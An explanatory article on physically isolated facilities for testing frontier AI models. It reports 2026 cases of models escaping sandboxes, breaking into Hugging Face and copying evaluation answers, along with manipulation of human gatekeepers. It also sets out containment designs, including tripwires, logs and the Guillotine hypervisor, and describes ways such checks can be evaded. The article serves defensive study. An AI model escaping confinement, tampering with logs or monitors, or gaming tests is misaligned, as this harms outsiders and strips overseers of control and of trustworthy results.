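# Air-gapped facilities for testing advanced AI models before release

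## What an air-gapped test facility is and what it is meant to prevent

An air-gapped test facility is a cluster of computers on which an AI developer or a government agency runs a new model and records what it does before anyone outside can use it. No cable or radio link connects the cluster to any outside network, and this physical separation is called the air gap. Frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of capability so far, are the usual candidates for such testing. The case is stronger still for a model with a new design whose abilities nobody has measured, because its developers cannot say beforehand how much containment they need. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, concluded that a container for such a system has to hold even if the system turns out to be much more intelligent than its builders expected.

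Air-gapped testing became an urgent subject in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By mid-October, more than 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter urging organisations to "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. People use the term "air gap" loosely, and how much the proposal would change depends on which definition is used.

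### Why the test is itself hazardous

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, such as attack a computer network. Publicly released models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen for such requests and block them. A test run with these safeguards in place mostly measures the safeguards. If the model refuses, the tester does not learn whether it could have done the task. This matters because users find ways around safeguards, and someone who steals the model can remove them.

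Testers often remove a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, did this when it switched off the classifiers on an OpenAI model for a hacking exercise that began in July 2026. OpenAI also runs its own cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the results help determine which safeguards the released model will need. Bringing out the most a model can do in a test is called elicitation. It can also involve giving the model better tools, more computing time or many attempts at the same problem.

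The tester then has an unrestrained model working on a task that rewards the conduct the tester is worried about. In the ExploitGym benchmark, for example, AI agents have to turn 898 real software vulnerabilities into working attacks, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). After the July breach, OpenAI measured how prone a model was to compromise the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. This is one company's figure for one benchmark, but it gives a rough measure of a problem that Babcock and colleagues had described in the abstract ten years earlier: "the tests that would reveal whether testing is safe are not necessarily safe themselves." Axios' *The people testing AI for danger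 can't keep up* (2026) also concluded from the breach that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear during testing, before release.

### Theft, escape and false results

People who call for isolation may want to keep thieves away from the model, to keep the model from acting on the outside world, or to be able to trust the test results. A particular measure can serve one of these goals without serving the others, but the goals are easy to confuse because disconnecting the model from outside networks seems to help with all three.

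One risk is theft of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone who copies the files containing them has the model. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a thief can then undo the safety training, and that the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposes keeping the weights encrypted until an authorised processor loads them. This would hinder an intruder who reached the storage, but it doesn't limit what the model does once it is running, when the processor has already decrypted the weights.

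Keeping a model from acting on the outside world is a different problem from preventing theft, because the attack would start from inside. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continual training of frontier models, describes a separate cluster for tests in which the model writes code and the machine executes it. Programs on that cluster cannot reach the internet or the developer's internal systems, which protects outsiders from the code the model writes. But the weights are presumably stored on another cluster, with the graphics processors that run the model, so the test cluster's defences would not stop a thief from taking them there.

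An air-gapped test facility is also meant to produce believable results. InfoCom reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of its test environment and copied the answers to an evaluation from GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Nobody stole the weights, and reading a public page does little harm, but the score was worthless as a measure of ability. The remedy is instrumentation, which records a model's actions, network traffic, internal activity and hardware use during a test. Good logs, kept where the model cannot alter them, would show the copying, but they would not by themselves prevent it or a break-in.

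An air gap is weakest at protecting the integrity of test results. Babcock and colleagues write that it "does nothing to preserve the integrity of test data or the test hardware". Even a fully isolated model can produce a false score if it can edit its own logs or find answers that an earlier run left on the disk.

### Degrees of isolation

A language model on its own only produces text. Other software carries out the commands in that text, often on a different machine. Full isolation therefore means confining both the computers that run the model and the computers that run its commands. Milder forms of isolation usually confine only the computers that run the commands.

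The mildest form of isolation is a software setting that turns off internet access. It stops the model's programs from contacting outside addresses directly, but the tester has to trust that whoever wrote the rule thought of every route, including internal services that have their own internet access. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a conference talk in which Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, puts OpenAI's July environment in this class. He describes it as a rule on a shared cloud machine, whereas an air gap would have meant an unplugged cable. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI also ran the models' commands on isolated virtual computers, but he is right that the models were not physically disconnected from the internet.

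A sandbox is a restricted software environment that keeps a program from accessing the rest of the system, including files and connections outside its allotment. The operating system enforces those limits, so the tester has to trust that it has no usable flaw and that any openings left on purpose, such as for installing software, are harmless. How far that trust is justified depends on the program being tested. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that an internal model had found a hole in its sandbox after an hour and posted its results to a public code repository. Earlier models had been less persistent and had not managed it. The fact that a sandbox contained last year's model may therefore be very weak evidence that it will contain this year's.

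A virtual machine gives the program a whole simulated computer running on a real one. If the program takes over the operating system, it still controls only the simulated computer. Security then depends on the hypervisor, the software that creates the virtual machine and keeps it apart from others. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues considered virtual machines a significant improvement, but noted that researchers were still finding flaws in the leading products. They also worried about graphics processors, which shared memory with the host computer and lacked the protections of ordinary processors. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its research environment in 2026, they found ways out of virtual machines, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed the vulnerabilities.

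A network perimeter around the whole cluster limits what a program can reach if it escapes its virtual machine. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to run its clusters on Amazon's cloud in "isolated virtual private cloud network environments". These are software-defined partitions of the provider's shared network that keep an escaped program from reaching other customers or the internet. The developer still has to trust the cloud provider, the filtering rules and every link that stays open for staff and support services. A setup in which models cannot reach the live internet, but some of these managed links may remain, is usually called an offline environment. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without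 The Internet* (2026). Anthropic restricted such access across its internal evaluations the same month, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

Physical disconnection removes the route out of a network that a perimeter only guards, so a mistake in a filtering rule cannot let anything out. Security specialists told Alspach, in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Strictly, an air gap means physical disconnection, but the term is also used for weaker forms of isolation. IBM's *What is an air gap?* distinguishes physical from "logical" and cloud air gaps, and rates the physical kind as the most secure and the hardest to keep up to date. The scientists' letter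 quoted by Karadeglija (2026) in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* explains airgapping as "disconnecting from the internet", which an offline environment would satisfy on a generous reading. *Thomson* calls its test cluster "air-gapped and firewalled", although a strict air gap would leave no connection for a firewall to filter. OpenAI had some reason to complain in 2024 that "airgap" is "an underspecified term". Vendors such as VIDIZMO, in *Air-Gapped AI*, also use "air-gapped AI" differently, to mean a customer's private, disconnected installation. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, describe the purpose of such installations as keeping the customer's data away from outsiders.

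Even a true air gap depends on trusting the people who work behind it. Babcock and colleagues expected that developers might create a connection themselves to get around a technical problem. A disconnected computer also gives off radio waves and sound, which can carry signals across the gap. *What is air gapping?* notes that physical isolation was considered adequate until researchers demonstrated this. TEMPEST, a US National Security Agency project, provides recommendations for air-gapped systems.

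The last degree of isolation is a shielded building with controlled entry. Shielding weakens stray signals, and entry controls reduce the risk from staff. The controls OpenAI listed in 2024 include heavy fortification, round-the-clock monitoring, a ban on carrying data-bearing devices in or out, and two-person rules, which prevent anyone from doing sensitive work alone. The research institute RAND grades this kind of protection on five security levels. The highest, SL5, is meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. Even then, the operator has to trust the hardware makers, staff who could collude, and anything allowed into the building.

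### What still has to cross the gap

People and data still have to move in and out of an air-gapped facility. Staff bring in the model, the software that runs it, later updates to that software, and the test material, which for an agent may include a mock network to attack or a stored copy of part of the web. They take out the results. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes the usual way to move data, which is to copy it to a removable device such as a USB drive and carry the device across by hand.

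A data diode, a piece of hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, can transfer data without anyone carrying it by hand. Computertrends reports that the US nuclear regulator requires either a diode or an air gap between a reactor's safety systems and outside communications. Reactor operators want readings to come out and no commands to go in, so their diode points outwards. This arrangement suits a model under test badly because the possible threat is inside. An outward diode would let the model send data out, though it could not receive a reply that way. An inward diode lets in models and test material and blocks anything from leaving by that path, so the results need another way out.

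The best-known breach of an air gap is Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers identified in 2010. It reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no connection to the internet, and damaged centrifuges there. Stuxnet is generally thought to have crossed the gap on a removable drive. An AI test facility would face the same danger with every update it accepts. It would have to be careful about outgoing material too. Babcock and colleagues argue that above some level of intelligence, even a system's log files and performance figures need careful handling.

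Each crossing can have its own checks, but checks take time, and AI research involves many crossings. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an unnamed OpenAI security engineer, who wrote that training draws on many tools and resources and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. Both were talking mainly about training. Isolation should be easier for a facility that only tests, since a finished model goes in once and far fewer people need to work on it. Elicitation reduces that advantage, because testers who want the most a model can do keep changing its tools and instructions between runs, and every change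 must either cross the gap or be made by someone working inside.

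## An early specification: the AGI container of 2016 and 2017

### Persuading the keeper

People see whatever output leaves an air-gapped facility. Long before any model could break into a computer, writers on AI safety worried that an AI could manipulate those people. One early proposal was to keep an advanced AI on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until they were satisfied that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a system much more intelligent than its keepers would talk them into releasing it.

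In 2002 Yudkowsky turned the disagreement into a game, the AI-box experiment. He played the AI over a private text chat, and a person who doubted that anyone could persuade him to release the AI played the gatekeeper. They agreed on only two rules, secrecy and a minimum of two hours. Yudkowsky says he offered no real-world reward and would have counted only a voluntary release as a win. Nathan Russell played gatekeeper in March and stood to gain $10 by refusing. David McFadzean played in July for $20. Both let the AI out. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, says that Yudkowsky and Justin Corwin, who ran games of his own, won many but not all of their games.

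The evidence is thin, and Yudkowsky himself calls it "strictly anecdotal". The players never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge what changed the gatekeepers' minds. The game also let one person decide on the release alone, whereas a real facility can require several people to agree. Still, two people who had been sure they would refuse gave way to another human within an evening, which is a reason not to rely on a gatekeeper's confidence.

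*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined a more modest design, the "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. It reviewed various methods of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this design. An answer can do harm if someone acts on it. Developers could restrict the oracle further, to a handful of multiple-choice questions. Babcock and colleagues accepted in 2016 that this would work against persuasion, but thought it would make the system far less useful and much harder to study.

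### What the container must guarantee

Babcock and colleagues thought competitive projects would not adopt measures as burdensome as these, and asked whether less demanding ones could still reduce the risk. They studied the containment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks, while its developers are still testing it and don't know what it can do.

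They illustrate the danger with an AGI whose only objective is a high score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already used bugs in the game to get results that ordinary play does not allow. The AGI would see such bugs as part of its world, just like running and jumping, and might then look for more in the software that runs the game and on the server underneath. It could do this just to raise its score, without any hostility to people or wish for freedom.

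A container, in the paper's sense, is an addition to the software the AI runs on. It upholds certain guarantees, or invariants, whatever the AI does. Ideally, the AI would behave like a mathematical function, always giving the same output for the same input and changing nothing else in the machine. Each of the six invariants rules out one kind of departure from that ideal.

The container has to close every channel that the developers did not intend. It must block internet access and also prevent the AI from signaling through radio interference, reading deleted files that remain on a disk, or storing information where an AI in a later test could find it.

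The AI must have no control over log files or debugging information. A programmer who inspects the system should see the computation that took place, and nothing that the AI wrote for the programmer to see.

Reliable checks have to run alongside the AI. Some are simple tests inside the program that check whether its values make sense. Others are intrusion detection systems, which halt the run and alert the developers if the AI escapes part of its confinement or explores parts of the machine it has no reason to explore. A check that shuts the AI down is called a tripwire. The AI must not be able to remove its tripwires or examine them closely.

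Developers should be able to repeat a run on the same inputs, with extra recording switched on, and get the same behaviour, so all randomness has to come from a known starting number. Exact repetition is difficult with today's large models because they run on many processors at once, and small differences in the order of the arithmetic can change their output.

After a test, the developers need to restore the hardware to a pristine state. Wiping the disks is not enough if the AI was able to rewrite firmware, the low-level software stored inside the components, so the container must never allow this.

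Tests that run at the same time, or on the same hardware, must not be able to exchange information. Closing the ordinary connections between them is not enough, because one program can sometimes detect another through side effects such as timing.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy gave usability almost as much weight as the six, although it is not one of them. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they argued that a researcher who finds a container obstructive may break something essential to its security just to get on with the work. They wanted container developers to try out prototypes with working AI researchers and to support the tools those researchers already used. They also sorted containment measures by how much they hinder the people who work with them.

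| Level | Cost to researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About that of adopting a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Specialised hardware; independent live supervision, tested with drills; stopping the AI from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs |
| Heavy | Severe loss of performance or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order; running the AI entirely on encrypted data; a data centre in a very inaccessible place |

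The specification predicted that light measures would be insufficient for an AGI that can improve itself, and that developers in a race would reject heavy ones because they would fall behind. A responsible developer would therefore probably accept the medium level at most. The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, since OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models' access to the live internet only after models had got past weaker barriers.

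### Why an air gap is not enough

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues considered whether airgapping alone would be enough for laboratory tests, where physical disconnection is possible. They repeated their 2016 point that disconnection leaves the test results and the hardware unprotected, and added that it leaves the monitoring systems unprotected too. Of the six invariants, an air gap helps only with closing unintended channels. If the AI tampered with its test results, the developers would rely on those results and approve its release.

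An air gap also doesn't isolate the computers inside the cluster from one another. The specification assumes that an AGI would need many computers, connected to each other but not to the internet. Each would run the untrusted AI alongside an enforcer, a program with the authority to stop it. No existing sandbox suited this arrangement. Graphics processors, which the 2016 paper had already raised as a concern, made containment harder. The 2017 paper suggests checking and limiting the commands that reach these processors, but acknowledges uncertainty about how best to deal with the risk. Guillotine, a later hardware design, gives the enforcer its own processors.

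### The seven subproblems

The 2017 paper divides containment into seven subproblems: the threat model, the trade-off between security and usability, sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, concrete mechanisms, and graceful degradation. It covers all seven thinly rather than leave a blind spot, and some entries are little more than research programmes.

A threat model describes what an attacker wants and is able to do. The container's threat model relied on the theory that an AI with almost any goal will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and copy itself, because these help with most goals. If the theory proved wrong, it was still meant to serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of containment. The threat model also distinguished AIs by their abilities. An AI good at hacking might escape through a software flaw, one good at technology research might find physical side effects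 to exploit, and one good at manipulation might target the staff. The proposal called for estimates of which flaws an AI could find at each level of intelligence. Such estimates would be useful but would probably go out of date quickly, since in 2026 an OpenAI model found a way out of a sandbox that had held its predecessors.

Sensitive information covers anything that would help the AI plan an escape, such as details of the container, personal facts about the researchers, or books on psychology and computer security. Security specialists usually distrust a defence that depends on secrecy, but the specification treats it as more reasonable here because researchers control everything that a contained AI learns from. This part of the specification has aged worst, because developers now train language models on a large share of the public web, which includes manuals for the software that confines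 them and probably the two container papers as well. An operator can still withhold the details of a particular facility. The specification also makes a stronger suggestion, which is to keep the AI from working out that it is a piece of software in a larger world. That is hardly possible with a model that has read about that world at length, and some current models recognise when they are being tested.

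The authors saw one advantage on the human side, which is that a facility can carefully screen and train the few people who need to deal with the AI directly. But they warned that high-stakes work is stressful, that a working prototype would attract spies, and that an employee might release the AI on purpose for ideological reasons. They also feared that the AI's messages could reach people outside the trained group, who might then do something that looks harmless, such as plugging in a device. They noted that nobody had yet explored countermeasures to persuasion. Even an intrusion report may have to leave out some of what the AI wrote, because the text might influence whoever reads it.

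Tripwires are either semantic or technical. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the AI's plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. A technical tripwire responds to how the program runs, such as the AI having modified its own code. The 2017 paper argued that no one could yet design semantic tripwires in detail, because the algorithms of a future AGI did not exist, so it recommended working on technical ones. It also warned that developers may switch off a tripwire that seems to give false alarms. Both the temptation to do this and the danger grow with the number of experiments.

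### Layers that fail differently

The two remaining subproblems, mechanisms and graceful degradation, belong together. Graceful degradation means that the failure of one part does not bring down the whole. The paper insists on it because a search of a public database of software flaws showed that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product examined had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years. The rate at which new ones were appearing suggested that many more would follow.

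The proposed container surrounds the AI with several barriers, so that it could attack an outer barrier only after breaking the ones inside it. The proposal groups the available mechanisms into five categories: physical isolation, programming languages that exclude certain errors, operating-system sandboxes, virtual machines, and emulators that imitate a processor instruction by instruction. A container should draw on as many categories as feasible, because two products from the same category tend to have similar limitations and the second may add little.

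Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a one-in-ten chance of finding a usable flaw in each of two barriers. It gets through both one time in a hundred if the flaws are unrelated, but one time in ten if both barriers contain the same faulty component, in which case the second barrier adds no protection. Even very different barriers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model skilled enough to defeat one is more likely than average to defeat the next. Intrusion detection helps because barriers without alarms only delay a patient attacker. If breaking the first barrier sets off an alarm and ends the run, the model loses its progress before it can start on the second.

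Neither paper reports a working container. The 2016 paper states that no available software met all its requirements, but that someone could probably build one from existing parts and a few new ones. It proposes testing the container by putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see what the researcher could do, much as OpenAI later did with its own agents. The 2017 paper presents containment as a tool for testing AI systems while researchers work on more durable safety properties, such as a willingness to accept correction, and not as a long-term solution.

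### The undecidability objection

The strongest theoretical challenge to this programme holds that containment is impossible even in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the theory of computation to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond the best human minds. Their argument depends on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and a programmer can often tell which by reading the code. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program and every input. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable. One can show that a new problem is undecidable by showing that any solution to it would also solve the halting problem, and the authors do this for harm:

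1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker, Harm(R, D). For any program R and any input D, it always finishes, and it answers "yes" exactly when running R on D would harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, once T has finished, carries out an action certain to harm humans.
3. T on its own harms nobody, because it only computes and has no contact with the outside world. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action.
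4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is "yes" if and only if T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, and therefore the perfect harm checker does not exist.

The paper extends its argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence can run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. A checker for the superintelligence would then have to work for all programs, so the paper concludes that the containment problem is incomputable.

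### What follows from the proof

The reasoning from step 1 to step 5 is sound, but "containment" in this argument means something different from the container of 2016. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy is a perfect filter, which has to judge every action. A container removes channels without judging anything, so a missing cable blocks harmful and harmless messages alike. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce their question by imagining that the superintelligence is already perfectly contained so that experts can test it, and then ask whether the experts could be sure of deciding correctly when to let it out. Step 3 also relies on isolation, since T is harmless only because it is cut off. The theorem is therefore about the decision to release an AI and does not rule out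 isolating one.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, argues that the proof rules out a procedure that works for every program, while engineers are interested in particular ones. A program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence may run any program. CSER answers that builders could design a superintelligence not to. This answer is the weakest part of the reply for today's test facilities, because the agents that most need isolation are those built to write and run code.

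Even when a problem is undecidable in general, particular cases can sometimes be proved. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint of the same work, illustrates the difficulty with the "busy beaver" problem, which asks for the most that a program of a given size can write before it stops. No procedure solves it for programs of every size. At the time, about 40 programs with only five internal states had not been proved to run forever. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, but that took decades of work on programs vastly simpler than an AI model.

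Real computers also have limited memory, unlike Turing's idealised machine. A disconnected computer that receives no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle one can work out whether its program halts. This has no value for prediction, because one gigabyte of memory holds about 8.6 billion bits, and the number of possible states is 2 raised to that power. A time limit is more useful, because a tester who cuts the power after an hour does not need to know whether the program would ever have stopped.

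The proof also does not apply to a checker that approves a program only when it has a proof that the program is harmless, and rejects all others. Such a checker may reject HaltHarm, but the rejection does not show whether T halts, so step 4 fails and no contradiction follows. The checker will also reject some harmless programs. Similarly, some of the programming languages in the container's second category reject certain correct programs to exclude a whole class of dangerous errors. Alfonseca and colleagues concede in the 2021 version that approximate solutions exist, but say that the best of them leaves "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They do not consider that all of the errors could be unnecessary refusals. For a test facility, such an error means a delayed experiment, which is much less serious than a wrongful release.

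It is still hard to say what the checker should prove. We can state precisely that a program never writes outside its own memory, but nobody has an equally precise statement of "harms no one", and a released model's effects depend on what people do with it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does, has worked for restricted programs and inputs, such as in train scheduling, while a superintelligence would take the whole world as its input. CSER agrees that complex programs can have unintended consequences and considers this a serious source of risk. So a facility can prove useful things about parts of its container, but it can't expect a proof that the model inside will be harmless after release.

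The 2016 preprint also considers whether experience could replace proof. People run billions of programs on connected machines with no formal guarantee, and they are right to feel safe in practice. The preprint expresses doubt, independent of the theorem, that this confidence carries over to a system that learns and adapts. Yampolskiy, one of the container's designers, later went further in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arguing that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. This is compatible with the 2017 paper, which proposed only a place to run tests.

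Inside the facility, the objection applies to whatever the staff let out. They can unplug a cable without judging whether anything is harmful, but passing on a model's report or code requires that judgement, and no filter can make it perfectly for everything a model might write. An operator can choose a filter strict enough to be safe, but at the extreme it would allow only a few yes-or-no answers, as in heavy containment, and leave out most of what the researchers ran the test to learn.

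## Guillotine: a hardware and data-centre design for isolating a hostile model

The container papers of 2016 and 2017 listed the guarantees a container must provide but left most of the hardware unspecified. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes how to build a machine to confine a hostile model, down to the wiring of its processors. The proposal combines a hypervisor, new chips and physical shut-off equipment with laws that would require developers to use them.

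### A hostile model on a shared processor

The attacker in this design is a trained model that receives inputs and produces outputs, possibly with access to databases, networks or industrial equipment. Mickens and colleagues focus on deployed models, but a model under test runs in much the same way, so most of the design also applies to a test facility. They assume the model may escape by accident or on purpose. They worry especially about a model that studies the hypervisor and the hardware to find a way out, and one that keeps improving itself.

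Engineers designed ordinary cloud hypervisors to let many customers share a machine without reading each other's data, not to contain a hostile model. The customer's program and the hypervisor run on the same processor cores. The processor gives them different privileges, so the program cannot read the hypervisor's memory directly. But to save time, each core keeps copies of recently used data and guesses which instructions will come next. The hypervisor leaves traces in these temporary records, and a program can sometimes use them to work out what the hypervisor has been doing, a leak known as a side channel.

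Cloud providers worry about side channels mainly because they can expose customers' secrets. In Guillotine, even a leak that exposes no such secrets matters, because it could reveal to the model how its confinement works. The published design may already be available to the model, so the separation mainly protects the details of a particular installation and what its hypervisor is doing at a given moment.

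### Separate cores and separate memory

Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores. After start-up, the model cores run only the model's code. Each group of cores has its own memory and caches, and no wire connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, so a mistake in the privilege settings cannot expose that memory. Separating the cores and caches also removes the side channels that depend on sharing them.

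Wires do run from the hypervisor cores to the model cores, so a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can set watchpoints, which alert it when the model uses a chosen piece of code or memory. It can also clear a model core's temporary records, where the model might have hidden information for later use. This would help meet the 2016 requirement that nothing pass from one test to the next.

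The hypervisor also fixes which parts of memory a model core may run as program code. The model cannot add or overwrite code there, which is meant to stop it from improving its own software. This restriction probably achieves less than Mickens and colleagues hope. A Python program, for example, is data that another program reads and executes, so a model with a Python interpreter on its cores could still run new programs. To prevent this, an operator would have to leave such interpreters out or put them on a separate machine.

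The separation makes the hypervisor simpler, because it no longer has to divide a core's time or memory among several guests or simulate devices for them. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove its code correct mathematically, as researchers have done for some small hypervisors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers such a proof possible for a lightweight hypervisor, but cautions that security may reduce performance. The proof would still depend on the chips working as specified.

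### Recorded channels and inspection from outside

A model core has no direct connection to a network card, a disk or even a graphics processor. It reaches each of them through a port, a permission from the hypervisor to use one particular device. The model writes its request into a small region of memory shared with the hypervisor and signals a hypervisor core. That core examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared memory. The hardware limits the rate of these signals so that the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor with them.

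The hypervisor cores can log all the model's inputs and outputs because every exchange passes through them. They can also read the model's memory, which lets them log its intermediate states. The model cannot reach these logs, so Guillotine protects the test record in a way that an air gap alone does not.

A program called the misbehaviour detector examines what the hypervisor observes. It could screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, or look for suspicious patterns inside the neural network and interrupt the response. Mickens and colleagues do not specify its design, although the whole system relies on it. They begin their case for Guillotine by noting that researchers cannot reliably explain what happens inside large models. The hypervisor may therefore hold a complete copy of a model's internal state that nobody can interpret. If the detector misses a harmful act, Guillotine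 records the act but does not stop it.

Guillotine is not air-gapped in normal operation, because the model may use a network through a port, although the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, which Mickens directs, describes it as air-gapped. When the hypervisor opens an encrypted connection, it identifies itself as the host of a potentially dangerous model so that the computer at the other end can take precautions. It also rejects connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, which is meant to keep confined models from improving one another.

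### Six isolation levels

The operator can tighten the model's confinement in stages. The top level is a control console, a separate machine with seven human administrators and its own wiring to the hypervisor cores.

| Level | What happens to the model | What leads to it | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | It uses its permitted ports under observation | Normal operation | None needed |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, logs more, or both | An alarm or an administrators' vote | Vote |
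| Severed | It loses all ports, but its cores stay on for examination | An alarm or a vote | Vote |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and equipment disconnects the network and power cables | An alarm or a vote; automatic after a hypervisor fault or lost contact with the console | Vote, then reconnection |
| Decapitation | As Offline, but the equipment damages the cables | A vote or an alarm; the paper names no specific trigger | Vote, then new cables fitted by hand |
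| Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or similar means destroys the cores, cables and cooling | A vote or an alarm; the paper names no specific trigger | None |

Three of the seven administrators can move the model to a stricter level, but moving it to a looser one takes five. The hypervisor's software can tighten the level by itself but cannot relax it. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular messages, called heartbeats. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes Offline, so a model gains nothing by cutting off its administrators.

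The voting rule addresses the weakness of the AI-box experiment, in which one person could release the AI. A model would have to persuade five administrators to loosen its confinement. If it persuaded four, the other three could still shut it off. If each administrator had a one-in-ten chance of giving in, independently of the others, at least five of the seven would do so in about one in 5,700 cases. If the chance were one in two, it would happen in 23% of cases. Real administrators read the same reports and talk to each other, so their decisions are not independent and the protection would be weaker than in this calculation.

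The same rule is hard to defend for the destructive levels. The paper sets no higher threshold for them, so three people could apparently order the destruction of a data centre, while restoring a model's network access would take five. It also does not bar the software from ordering destruction without a vote. Destruction achieves little if a copy of the model exists elsewhere, and it destroys evidence. Offline also loses some evidence, because ordinary working memory loses its contents without power, so Severed is the most useful level for an investigation.

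### From loading to alarm

Suppose a developer wants to test how well a new model can attack a mock company network. The staff first load the hypervisor. The console then checks the machine by remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report on what it is and which software it has loaded. If the report is in order, the console has the model loaded onto the model cores. The administrators begin at Probation and allow two ports, one to the graphics processors and one to the mock network.

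The model begins its attack. For each step, the log records the request, the reply and, if the developer wants them, copies of the model's memory. After some hours, the model sends a request to contact an address outside the mock network. A hypervisor core rejects and records the request. The detector finds that the request is unrelated to the task and sends an alarm to the console, and the hypervisor moves the model to Severed.

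The model can no longer reach anything, but its cores are still running. The staff read its memory and give it simulated replies to see what it would have done next. If three administrators suspect that the model has found a flaw in the hypervisor, they can take it Offline. If the request turns out to be a harmless mistake, five administrators have to agree before the test resumes.

This alarm was easy to raise because the address was plainly out of bounds. In a hacking test, however, the model is supposed to break into computers, so an attempt to escape through the mock network might look like ordinary progress. The detector would need an exact definition of the permitted target's boundaries.

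### What it would take to build

Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements. They published the design at a workshop for new ideas in operating systems, and its central part needs processors that nobody makes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which proposes a different way to control AI agents, describes Guillotine as running on ordinary processors, with special chips as a later step. According to the original paper, however, the design requires new support in the chips. An operator could reserve some cores of an existing machine for the hypervisor, but this would not separate the memory and caches as Guillotine requires.

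Performance could be a serious problem. Engineers at Edera, a company that sells hypervisors, object in *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* that all traffic between the model and its devices would have to pass through the hypervisor cores. Graphics processors do most of the computation for a large model, and they need data very quickly. The engineers expect significant bottlenecks and point out that the Guillotine paper does not discuss them.

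The slowdown would depend on how the graphics processors running the model communicate, which the paper does not specify. Developers usually spread a large model over many of these processors, which exchange partial results through direct links. Routing those exchanges through the hypervisor cores might make the model impractically slow, but keeping them on the direct links would let much of the model's activity bypass the recorded channels. A test facility can tolerate delay better than a commercial service can, but testers who make fewer attempts in the available time may underestimate what the model can do.

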